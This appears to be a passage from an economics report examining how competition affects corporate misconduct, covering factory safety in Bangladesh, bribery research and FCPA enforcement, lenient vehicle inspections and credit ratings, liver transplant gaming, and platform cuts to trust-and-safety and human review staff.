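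The campaigns led to large real wage increases at the targeted plants without a significant loss of jobs, but profits and investment fell and smaller plants became more likely to close. The wage increases support Shleifer's view that protesters can influence a company with a valuable brand. The fall in profits suggests that the brands did not cover the full cost of the higher wages, and that their suppliers, which had thinner margins, bore at least part of it. The study measured wages, which are easier for outsiders to check than the strength of a building.

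### The Bangladesh Accord and safety committees

A few weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, brands and international unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected the brands' suppliers and published the results, and brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. By October 2014, the engineers had found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories. Private auditors had visited many of those factories for years.

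Under the Accord, a factory that undercut its neighbors by saving money on fire doors now risked losing many of its largest customers at once. The agreement also required brands to offer terms that made repairs affordable. In practice, factory owners paid for the repairs, according to an opinion article in Supply Chain Dive, which warned that low prices could leave them unable to maintain the improvements. Ten years after the collapse, a report by New York University's business school, described by Just Style, found that large export factories had become safer but that brands' purchasing practices still harmed workers. The drop in prices that Anner found happened while the Accord was in force, so better safety did not depend on higher prices, at least in the early years.

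Factory owners, brands and unions jointly govern the RMG Sustainability Council, which has run the inspections in Bangladesh since 2020. The owners' share of control could make repairs easier to agree on, but it also gives them some influence over their inspector. The brands' binding commitments continue under a successor agreement, the International Accord, which they renewed in 2023 and extended to Pakistan. Small subcontractors that do not supply the signatories directly are harder to reach under either arrangement.

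Twenty-nine other buyers, mostly North American, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Laura Boudreau of Columbia University worked with it on an experiment published in 2024, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many existed only on paper. The Alliance provided training and monitoring to make the committees work in a randomly chosen group of the 84 factories studied, while the others waited.

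Compliance with the law improved, and measures of safety improved slightly. Boudreau found no evidence of harm to wages, employment or productivity. Better-managed factories accounted for most of the gains. Buyers can therefore make some improvements through inexpensive enforcement, even without paying higher prices. A committee can keep exits clear and organize fire drills, but rebuilding a weak column requires money that a poor supplier may not have.

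### Supply-chain law in the European Union

The European Union's due-diligence directive of 2024 was meant to make large companies look for labor and environmental abuses among their suppliers and act on them. Lawmakers postponed it in April 2025 and then narrowed it with a law known as Omnibus I, which entered into force on March 18, 2026. The original directive would have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The new thresholds are about 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Member states have until July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies' duties begin a year later.

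The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that lawmakers also removed a common EU rule on when victims could sue, but largely kept the duty to look for risks along the whole supply chain. Without that rule, the share of the harm it causes that a company pays for will depend more on each country's law. A brand that expects to pay nothing after a factory fire has less reason to spend 10 cents a shirt on preventing one.

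Supporters argued that the changes would reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive (CDX, *EU Council Adopts Final Omnibus I Package*, 2026). They also wanted to stop large companies from passing their obligations down to smaller ones (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The concern about smaller firms is reasonable, because a brand can comply on paper by sending its suppliers long questionnaires while still demanding lower prices.

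In the competitiveness argument, European companies are Adams's reluctant manufacturers and foreign rivals are the tenth manufacturer, who undercuts them. The directive partly addresses this concern because it also covers foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in sales inside the EU. The largest rivals within Europe would therefore face the same duties wherever they are based. The argument is stronger for European companies that sell elsewhere, where their competitors may have no such duties, and for those that compete at home with foreign sellers too small for the law to cover.

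## Bribery as a competitive necessity

Cost-reducing bribes lower a firm's costs, as when an importer pays to evade a tariff, while extortive bribes buy something the firm was already due, such as a permit. Shleifer's view that competition spreads only cost-reducing bribes goes back to a 1993 paper he wrote with Robert Vishny. Competition may even reduce extortion, because an official cannot take profits that a firm does not have.

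The firm in the earlier example sells 100,000 units that cost $9.00 each to make honestly. Suppose a $20,000 bribe would let it evade $50,000 in tariffs. Now suppose instead that an official can withhold the firm's permit until it pays a bribe.

| Market price | Honest profit | Profit with the tariff bribe | Most an official could extort from an honest firm without causing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
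| $10.00 | $100,000 | $130,000 | $100,000 |
| $9.20 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| $8.80 | loss of $20,000 | $10,000 | nothing |

The tariff bribe adds $30,000 to profit at every price, but officials can extort less as the price falls, which gives corrupt officials a reason to keep new competitors out.

Some bribes fit neither description. A firm that bribes officials for an exclusive license or an inflated government contract gains from the bribe, as the tariff evader does, but its gain comes from being sheltered from competition.

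### Measuring bribes with surveys

Few managers will admit a crime to an interviewer, so surveys ask about other firms. In its standard question, the World Bank notes that businesses sometimes have to make informal payments to officials to "get things done", then asks what percentage of sales a similar firm pays. Researchers usually treat the answer as what the respondent's own firm pays in bribes. But the manager may be guessing, and a manager who has just lost orders to rivals may overestimate how much they bribe.

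In the World Bank surveys used in *Corruption and Firm Growth* (Fisman, Guriev and colleagues, 2022), 14 percent of managers still declined to answer the question about bribes. Of those who reported no payments, 14 percent called corruption a severe obstacle to their business. They may have been hiding bribes, or they may have refused to pay and suffered for it. Struggling managers also tend to complain more about everything, so Fisman and colleagues adjusted for how much each one complained about electricity, transport and access to land.

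Researchers can check for false answers with a list experiment. One group of managers sees a list of harmless activities and reports only how many their firm has done. A second group sees the same list with bribery added. If the average rises from 2.0 to 2.3, about 30 percent of firms have bribed, though no individual manager has admitted it. *The effect of market competition on bribery in emerging economies* (Malesky, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.61 between Vietnamese provinces' results on such a test and their answers to the ordinary survey question about bribery. This suggests that the ordinary question identifies the more corrupt provinces fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that managers report the right amounts.

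Reverse causation is a harder problem, because bribery can also affect competition. It reduces competition when officials sell firms protection from competitors, but may let more firms enter when officials take bribes to ignore costly rules. To separate cause from effect, researchers look for an instrument, something that changes how much competition a firm faces but has no other connection with bribery.

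### What the studies found

Jakob Svensson's 2003 study of Ugandan firms found that, among firms that paid bribes, those with higher current and expected profits paid more, and those that could easily move their capital elsewhere paid less. This pattern is typical of extortion. Svensson did not test the effect of competition, but if officials charge what a firm can afford, lower profits should mean smaller bribes.

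Ades and Di Tella (1999) and Emerson (2006) compared countries and likewise found less corruption where competition was stronger. Alexeev and Song (2010), in *Corruption and Product Market Competition*, doubted that these studies had ruled out reverse causation and studied individual firms instead, using World Bank surveys of manufacturers in 33 countries, mostly from 2002 to 2005. Most of their calculations included roughly 2,200 to 9,000 firms. The average reported bribe was 1.5 percent of sales.

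In a simple comparison of these firms, those whose customers would leave over a price rise paid more in bribes, but so did those with larger market shares, and the number of competitors made no clear difference. Alexeev and Song then used each firm's machinery per worker and the share of its capacity in use as instruments for competition. Industries that need expensive machinery are harder to enter, and firms with idle machines compete harder for orders. With these instruments, more competition was associated with more bribery on every measure, though the link was not statistically significant for customers' reactions to prices. Doubling the number of competitors would raise bribes from 1.5 percent of sales to a little over 2 percent.

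That estimate depends heavily on the instruments. For example, if labor inspectors visit labor-intensive factories more often, those factories may pay more bribes regardless of how many competitors they have. When Alexeev and Song instead used capital per worker in the corresponding American industries, the effects of market share and the number of competitors were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

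Diaby and Sylwester (2015), in *Corruption and Market Competition*, applied a similar method to firms in post-communist countries. They too found that competition increased bribes, across several measures of competition. The link was weaker where firms faced other obstacles to doing business, which may themselves lead to bribery.

Malesky and colleagues used an annual survey of about 10,000 Vietnamese firms from 2006 to 2017. They called a market open if other firms in the same industry and province had needed an average of 30 days or less to register, and closed otherwise. In open markets, firms paid more in bribes where more of their neighbors called informal payments normal. In closed markets, bribes depended on uncertainty about government policy, measured by whether the province had a first-term leader. The open-market result suggests that managers copy their competitors even when they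 are not short of money, but an official who demands bribes from every firm in a province would produce much the same pattern.

Governments can also change how much a bribe saves. Sandra Sequeira's 2016 study of trade between South Africa and Mozambique found that importers paid significantly less in bribes after the average tariff fell by about 30 percent. Imports grew only weakly, apparently because many importers had already been evading the tariff. Opening a market to foreign competition can therefore reduce bribery if it also lowers the tax that firms were bribing to avoid.

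The best records of actual payments come from public works in Pakistan. *The Effect of Competition on Corruption* (Shahid and Litschig, 2024) draws on private ledgers that 28 contractors in Punjab province shared for 237 water and sanitation projects. About two-thirds of the contracts were rigged. The contractors submitted blank bids, and the government engineer filled them in so that the chosen firm won at the full budget. For every 100 rupees of budget, the winner paid about 15 in bribes and kept about 13 as profit.

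Sometimes a new firm appeared or a member of the ring grew impatient, and the contractors had to submit real bids. The winning price then fell by about 11 rupees per 100 and bribes fell by almost 6. The supervising engineer and the politicians who had sponsored the project bore most of that loss. Bribes still came to almost 10 rupees, because contractors needed officials to approve their work and release their money however they had won the job.

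### Why the results differ

The Pakistani study measured competition for a single contract, while the surveys compared whole industries. When bid-rigging breaks down, the contract price falls, leaving less money to share with officials. A manufacturer in a crowded industry may have more reason to bribe officials to avoid a tax. Both results can be true, and they fit the distinction between bribes that take a firm's profits and bribes that lower its costs.

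Country comparisons also differ from other studies in using broad corruption ratings that combine every kind of bribe. When competition increases because a government abolishes needless permits, the same change removes an occasion for bribery, so competition and honesty can rise together without one causing the other.

The survey results still support Shleifer less strongly than they first appear to. Alexeev and Song assumed that their respondents mainly had cost-reducing bribes in mind, but a manager who bribes an official to get an overdue permit would answer the question the same way.

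Measuring bribes as a share of sales creates a further problem, which Alexeev and Song's own model makes clear. Suppose *N* firms sell the same product at a unit cost of *c*, and nobody will pay more than *a* for it. If each firm pays a bribe of *b* per unit, equal to the cost it saves, the bribe's share of sales is

*b* / *p* = *b*(*N* + 1) / (*a* + *Nc*)

where *p* is the market price. The share rises with the number of firms only because the price falls. In the earlier example, the 20-cent bribe on each unit is 2 percent of a $10.00 price and 2.3 percent of an $8.80 price. A survey could therefore record more bribery in competitive markets even if no honest firm had started to bribe.

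### Whether bribery pays

If bribery is a competitive necessity, firms that refuse should fall behind. Fisman and colleagues tested this using surveys of almost 88,000 firms in 141 economies from 2006 to 2020. They compared firms in the same industry, region and year, so that national differences in growth would not distort the results.

In the more corrupt half of the countries, sales at firms that reported no bribes grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than at firms that paid small ones. That gap is large compared with the median firm's sales growth of 5.2 percent a year, and over ten years it would leave the bribing firm about a third larger. In the less corrupt half, firms that reported no bribes had no such disadvantage. In both halves, firms that paid larger bribes grew more slowly than those that paid smaller ones, and the advantage over firms that reported none disappeared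 when bribes reached around 10 percent of sales.

False answers probably do not explain why firms that reported paying no bribes grew slowly. The slow growth was concentrated in firms whose managers said they paid nothing but also called corruption a problem, and a manager hiding bribes would be more likely to avoid the subject. Fisman and colleagues suggest that corrupt officials deny permits and other opportunities to firms that refuse to pay. If so, even extortive bribes can spread through selection, because a firm that refuses an illegal fee may lose the chance to expand while its rivals pay and grow. This weakens the prediction that competition spreads only bribery that reduces costs.

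The study cannot show that bribery caused the difference in growth, because a well-connected owner might find it easier both to bribe and to win customers. Growth can also affect bribery. Bai and coauthors found that officials in Vietnam took less in bribes from firms as the firms grew. Earlier results on bribery and growth varied. Fisman and Svensson found that Ugandan firms that paid more in bribes grew much more slowly in the 1990s, while De Rosa and coauthors found in 2015 that bribing firms did better in most of Central and Eastern Europe.

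### The OECD convention and firms outside it

The United States made it a crime to bribe foreign officials in 1977, with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). American companies complained that their foreign competitors could still pay bribes, which helped persuade the government to seek an international agreement. A group of mostly rich countries negotiated the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which now has 46 signatories. Each must make it illegal for its own companies to bribe foreign officials. In 2010, reviewers from other member countries began checking more strictly whether governments enforced these laws.

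The convention binds only some competitors. To see how those bound and those not bound responded, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, collected more than 1,000 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. They used only cases that someone outside the bribing firm's home country had discovered. Otherwise, a country that started prosecuting its own companies would have appeared to become more corrupt.

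Bribery abroad fell among firms from countries that had entered the stricter reviews. Documented cases fell by about their earlier average, which would bring them almost to zero, where these firms had few competitors from other countries. But firms not yet subject to the stricter reviews bribed more where there were many such competitors. At the highest levels of competition, there were nearly twice as many added cases as prevented ones.

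A simple calculation shows why stricter enforcement could have this effect. Suppose a firm has a 20 percent chance of winning a contract that would earn it $10 million, so its bid is worth $2 million on average. If competitors withdraw because they can no longer bribe safely, its chance might rise to 30 percent and the value of its bid to $3 million. An upfront bribe of $2.5 million would then be worthwhile. In this example of the replacement effect, a firm bribes more because its rivals have stopped, whereas in Shleifer's argument an honest firm starts to bribe because its rivals do.

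These estimates cover only reported bribery, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of the total. Crippa and colleagues also inferred competition from trade between countries rather than from bids for the same contracts. The finding that displacement outweighed the reduction in bribery applies only to extremely competitive markets, so it does not show that the convention failed overall.

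### The change in United States enforcement

In February 2025 the U.S. government adopted the argument that American companies had made in the 1970s. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) directed the attorney general to open no new FCPA cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to write new guidelines that considered American competitiveness. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) criticized the law for prohibiting practices common among foreign competitors. President Trump told reporters that the law sounded good on paper "but practically it's a disaster", according to IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*.

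The pause ended in June 2025, when the Department of Justice issued its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). Under the guidelines, prosecutors are to prioritize bribery that involves drug cartels, harms identifiable American companies or threatens national security, and are not to pursue routine business practices. The FCPA already exempted small payments to speed up routine services, so it had never stopped American companies from paying some of the fees that officials extort.

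The guidelines acknowledge in a footnote that the largest FCPA cases have overwhelmingly been against foreign companies. This weakens the case for the pause, because the law restrains many of the competitors that American companies complain about, and relaxing it for everyone would free them too. The guidelines partly address this by focusing on bribery that causes American companies to lose business. DLA Piper sees a pattern of enforcement against non-US companies where American interests are at stake.

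Enforcement fell sharply at first. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) counted one corporate settlement in 2025 by the firm's usual method, the fewest in many years. The Justice Department also released companies such as ABB and Honeywell early from agreements that had settled older cases. But the department still won several trials in 2025 and indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026).

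Enforcement in 2026 has been mixed. In May, prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged $265 million bribery scheme to win solar energy contracts. They argued that India could handle the matter better, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). In July, the Scoular Company, a Nebraska agricultural business, agreed to pay a penalty of almost $9.8 million. It had used customs brokers to bribe Mexican officials to let its shipments skip border inspections, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The government thus punished an American company under the new guidelines for the kind of bribe that competition would be expected to spread.

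The Securities and Exchange Commission, which shares responsibility for enforcing the FCPA, had brought no new FCPA cases in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Prosecutions of individuals continued. In October, two former executives pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

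On November 16, the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). The law lets prosecutors charge foreign officials who demand bribes. If prosecutors use it widely, it could help companies that would rather not pay, because removing a corrupt official protects every firm that deals with that office.

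Critics think the pause did lasting damage. *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) argues that the pause, staff cuts and reversed sanctions have weakened American enforcement and leadership. *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* (Carrier and Carothers, 2026) makes a similar criticism but identifies sources of resilience in the United States and abroad. *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (Kozlov, 2026) points to signs that Europe will uphold anti-bribery rules without the United States. The European Union adopted common definitions and minimum levels of punishment for corruption offenses in April 2026. In May, Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021, with Ultra Electronics over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria.

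Crippa and colleagues' results partly support the White House's argument, because they suggest that less restricted companies take advantage when their competitors don't bribe. But the results support weaker enforcement only in the most competitive markets. In other markets, the convention seems to have prevented more bribery than it shifted to other companies, and bringing more countries into it would reduce that shift without letting American companies bribe.

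It will take years to learn whether American companies have bribed more since 2025. One of the executives who pleaded guilty in October 2026 had conspired to win and keep Brazilian government business, including a contract from 2008.

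## Vehicle inspections and credit ratings, where customers want leniency

A firm that evades a tariff or skips safety training saves money, and its customers may never find out. Other misconduct doesn't save the firm money but attracts customers because they benefit from it. Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests and companies want high credit ratings, so an inspector or rating agency that applies the rules risks losing business to a more lenient rival.

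Competition should do more harm in such markets. Customers who got what they wanted have no reason to complain to the authorities, and publicity about which suppliers are lenient would bring those suppliers more business. More rivals nearby also give a disappointed customer more places to try. As with the doctors on fixed fees described earlier, the risk is greatest where a strict supplier can't charge less.

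### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and gas stations to test vehicle emissions and fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzes all 28 million electronic tests of cars and other light vehicles at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

In these tests, an inspector reads the car's onboard computer, which stores a code and turns on the check-engine light when it detects a fault. A mechanic can erase the code just before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the car has been driven far enough to check itself again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two unset indicators, and newer cars can pass with one. An inspector can also cheat by testing a clean car of the same make and model. Inspectors in Atlanta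 passed 1,400 faulty vehicles this way in five months.

The inspection fee is small, but a loyal customer also brings in repair work. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. About 42 percent of all cars returned, so a station lost roughly one customer for every 22 cars it failed. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost about $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep half of that after direct costs. If a lost customer takes all this work elsewhere, failing a car costs the station about $50 over the next year.

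Failing a car can also bring the station a repair job, and half of a $450 bill is far more than $50. Bennett and colleagues consider this gain small compared with years of a customer's business, partly because owners can take a failed car elsewhere. They also note that an owner whose car still fails after $450 of repairs gets a one-year exemption. Still, a station that expected to get the repair job might prefer to fail the car, so the argument from incentives needs support from the test results.

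### How competition affected pass rates

The researchers could not see inspectors cheating, so they inferred leniency from pass rates that were higher than expected given the cars' make, model, age and mileage, the neighborhood, and the year of inspection. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Stations had an average of 1.6 rivals within that distance, weighted by the number of tests.

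On average, 93 percent of cars passed, and each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. That is about nine more passes per 10,000 tests, or about one more for every 80 failures. The first rival had roughly three times this effect. The table shows how the effect of each additional rival varied.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
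| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Non-luxury cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.073 |
| Stations open for a year or less | +0.293 |
| Stations testing only their own fleets | No increase |

These differences help rule out other explanations. The effect disappears at the model year when erasing codes became harder, whereas if cars in crowded areas were just in better condition, competition should appear to raise pass rates for newer cars too. Mechanics learning to cheat from neighboring garages would not explain why fleet stations, which have no customers to lose, differ from other stations. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, so garages had less reason to please them.

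New stations became the most lenient in response to rivals. They could not attract customers with low introductory prices, and about three-quarters of them closed within two years. New stations with no nearby rivals, however, were stricter than established ones.

In theory, competition should do more harm where the fixed fee is higher. Bennett and colleagues compared stations on either side of the border between the $27 and $11 zones and found no clear difference. The extra $16 may matter little compared with the profit from repairs.

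The study does not prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. The estimated effect is also small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that about 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. Earlier studies, mostly of older tailpipe tests, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Even if the figure for the inspections in this study was only 20 percent, rivals that close would account for less than a tenth of the fraud. But drivers will travel farther than that for a pass, so the study probably understates the effect of competition.

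### Swedish inspections without fixed prices

Sweden ended its state monopoly on car inspections and let private firms compete. Its parliament expected lower prices and continued high standards, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). The government designed the market to limit incentives to break the rules. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) studied 22.5 million tests from 2010 to 2015 and still found that stations facing strong competition were more lenient. The study used instrumental variables for competition, which makes its evidence on cause and effect stronger than the evidence from New York.

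Swedish inspection stations could compete on price. In *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market*, Habte (2018) found that car owners would pay about 9 percent more than the average price to avoid driving an extra kilometer, but that they also responded to prices. Competition can therefore make inspectors lenient even when prices are not fixed.

This counts against the simplest form of the irrelevance result. But that result does not cover stations whose margins are too thin for a discount, or stations that follow the rules mainly because they fear losing their license, which is worth less when competition is strong.

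### Credit ratings after Fitch expanded

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Many investment funds are allowed to buy only bonds rated BBB− or better, known as investment grade. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the early 1970s the companies that issue the bonds have mostly paid instead. One reason for the change was that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying for them.

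Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Fitch grew through mergers and new business, and its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could test how Moody's and S&P responded to its growth between 1995 and 2006.

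Becker and Milbourn found that ratings from the older agencies rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

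The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was 13 percent, companies rated below investment grade were an estimated 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default three years later. Where its share was 31 percent, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Bond prices also followed the ratings less closely. The default estimates are less certain, because fewer than 200 companies defaulted.

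Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. A bond may not default until ten years after an agency first rates it, so investors are slow to discover a careless agency. An agency that expects large future profits has a reason to protect its reputation, but a new rival weakens that reason by reducing those profits. The prospect of large profits can therefore give even firms without scruples a reason to behave well, unlike in Shleifer's argument.

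They also tested other explanations:

- **Fitch may have entered booming industries, where ratings were rising anyway.** Its share was almost unrelated to companies' profits, their debts or the number of ratings issued.
- **Companies may have published only their best ratings.** S&P and Moody's rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can refuse to pay but cannot escape the rating.
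- **Fitch may have grown where defaults were hard to predict.** Companies' accounts predicted defaults about as well in those industries as elsewhere.

### Conflicting evidence on ratings

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the American evidence and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This is a serious objection because Becker and Milbourn's case depends on comparing industries.

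International evidence supports Becker and Milbourn. In *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019) followed 3,714 companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. S&P's ratings became stricter after its regional market share rose. The study's best test comes from Japan, where American regulators officially recognized a local agency in 2007. The two big American agencies then lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to their ratings of other companies in the region. The recognition followed a change in American law, so it probably wasn't caused by how the big agencies had been rating Japanese companies.

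But stricter ratings are not always more accurate. Hung and colleagues found that American ratings fell over the period even though default rates were falling too, and that companies with unexpectedly low ratings later borrowed less. An agency with little competition may protect its reputation by being too harsh, because investors blame it more for failing to predict defaults than for being too cautious.

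The effect of competition may also depend on which agency is the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. None of these studies explains the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Those securities were more complex, and their issuers could avoid an agency by withholding information from it.

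### Liver transplants

American transplant centers compete for donated livers. About 6,000 patients a year received one in the early 2000s, and more than 2,000 died waiting. Most livers stayed in the district where they were donated. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care moved ahead of everyone else on the district's waiting list, and doctors had some freedom to decide who needed intensive care. A center could therefore help its own patients and perform more transplants by exaggerating how ill they were.

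Authorities accused the University of Illinois of overstating how sick its liver transplant patients were in Chicago, where several transplant centers competed. Some patients listed as being in intensive care reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare fined the university $2 million.

On March 1, 2002, a new system began ranking liver transplant patients by a score from three blood tests, and being in intensive care no longer affected their rank. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after in 50 districts, 23 of which had only one transplant center.

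| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transplant patients in intensive care, districts with one center | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of transplant patients in intensive care, districts with several centers | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average illness score of those in intensive care, districts with one center | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average illness score of those in intensive care, districts with several centers | 26.0 | 31.3 |

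Overall, the share of transplant patients in intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 percent after the reform, although the average transplant patient was slightly sicker than before. Before the reform, intensive-care patients in competitive districts were healthier than those elsewhere, which would not have been the case if those districts had just had sicker patients.

Snyder found no sign that the exaggeration sent livers to the wrong patients. Each center seems to have moved its own sickest patients up the list, so the centers' efforts canceled out. But the centers still used intensive-care beds for people who did not need them, and a center that stayed honest could have lost livers to its rivals. Snyder cautions that the study does not establish cause and effect, because he had no independent source of variation in the number of centers.

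### Who chooses the supplier and who is harmed

In each of these markets, competition makes suppliers serve the customers who can take their business elsewhere, while someone else bears the harm. People who breathe polluted air do not choose the inspection station, investors do not choose the agency that rates a bond, and patients at one transplant center have no say in how another center describes its own patients.

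Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk that found positive effects of competition among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. But investors also learn whether an analyst's short-term forecast was right sooner than they learn whether a credit rating was, so the source of income may not be the only reason for those effects.

Even investors who rely on credit ratings may not want accurate ones. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* includes the remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because investors do not want downgrades of bonds they already own. Letting investors choose the agency might therefore not remove all the pressure for leniency.

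### What changed conduct

The liver reform worked by replacing a judgment that centers could manipulate with blood tests that were much harder to fake. Heart transplants followed a similar pattern. Before the rules became stricter in 1999, areas with more centers had a larger share of transplant patients in the most urgent category. Scanlon and coauthors found that this link disappeared afterwards. The tighter limit on unset indicators in newer cars had a similar effect in New York, although the number of stations stayed the same.

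Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat stopped polluting factories from choosing their auditors and checked the auditors' work. New York let drivers choose their inspection stations and relied on enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of stations. These checks and consumer complaints led it to revoke 66 licenses and suspend 109, about one penalty for every 40 checks. Stricter limits on unset indicators don't stop an inspector from testing a different car, so some undercover checks would be needed even if every car on the road were new.

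## Cuts to trust-and-safety and human review staff since 2022

Trust and safety covers the staff and systems that online platforms use to find and limit abuse, fraud and harmful content. Moderators look at posts that users have reported or that software could not judge. Engineers build the software, policy staff write the rules, and risk reviewers examine new features before release. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated videos for TikTok for three years, said the content she removed included terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

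Much of the benefit of this work goes to people who pay the platform nothing. Suppose a moderator who costs $40,000 a year removes scams that would have cost the public $200,000. If the platform would bear a tenth of that loss, through users who leave or complain, dismissing the moderator saves it a net $20,000 and costs the public $180,000. American law keeps the platform's share of the loss low by blocking most lawsuits over what users post.

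Most advertisers, who are the platform's paying customers, do not want their ads next to violent videos. This gives them a reason to punish lenient moderation, unlike drivers, who benefit when emissions testers are lenient. But some advertisers are scammers, who also benefit from leniency. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive.

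### X after the takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The best staffing figures come from a January 2024 report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which had legally required the company to answer its questions. The regulator summarized the answers in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| Staff | Before the takeover | By May 2023 | Change |
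|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |

X had no full-time staff anywhere who worked only on hateful conduct. Its median time to respond to user reports rose by 20 percent for public posts and 75 percent for private messages. The delay for private messages probably mattered more, because X relied entirely on user reports to find hate there.

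Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut the whole workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a fall of about 80 percent and roughly the same as the cut to safety engineers. This looks more like general cost-cutting than a decision to economize on safety in particular. But X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, without giving them extra scrutiny, which saved little or no money.

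### Meta's fact-checkers, risk reviewers and moderators

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Users would write and rate corrections instead, as X users already did. Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech and refocused its moderation software on serious violations. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also take down fewer innocent posts.

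A few months later Meta changed how it checked its own products. For years, human reviewers had to consider whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content before it could be released. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases instantly receive a decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements, and would usually decide whether a person should review the project.

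Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept people for "novel and complex issues" and audited the automated decisions. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the documents Allyn and Bond saw, which show Meta also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

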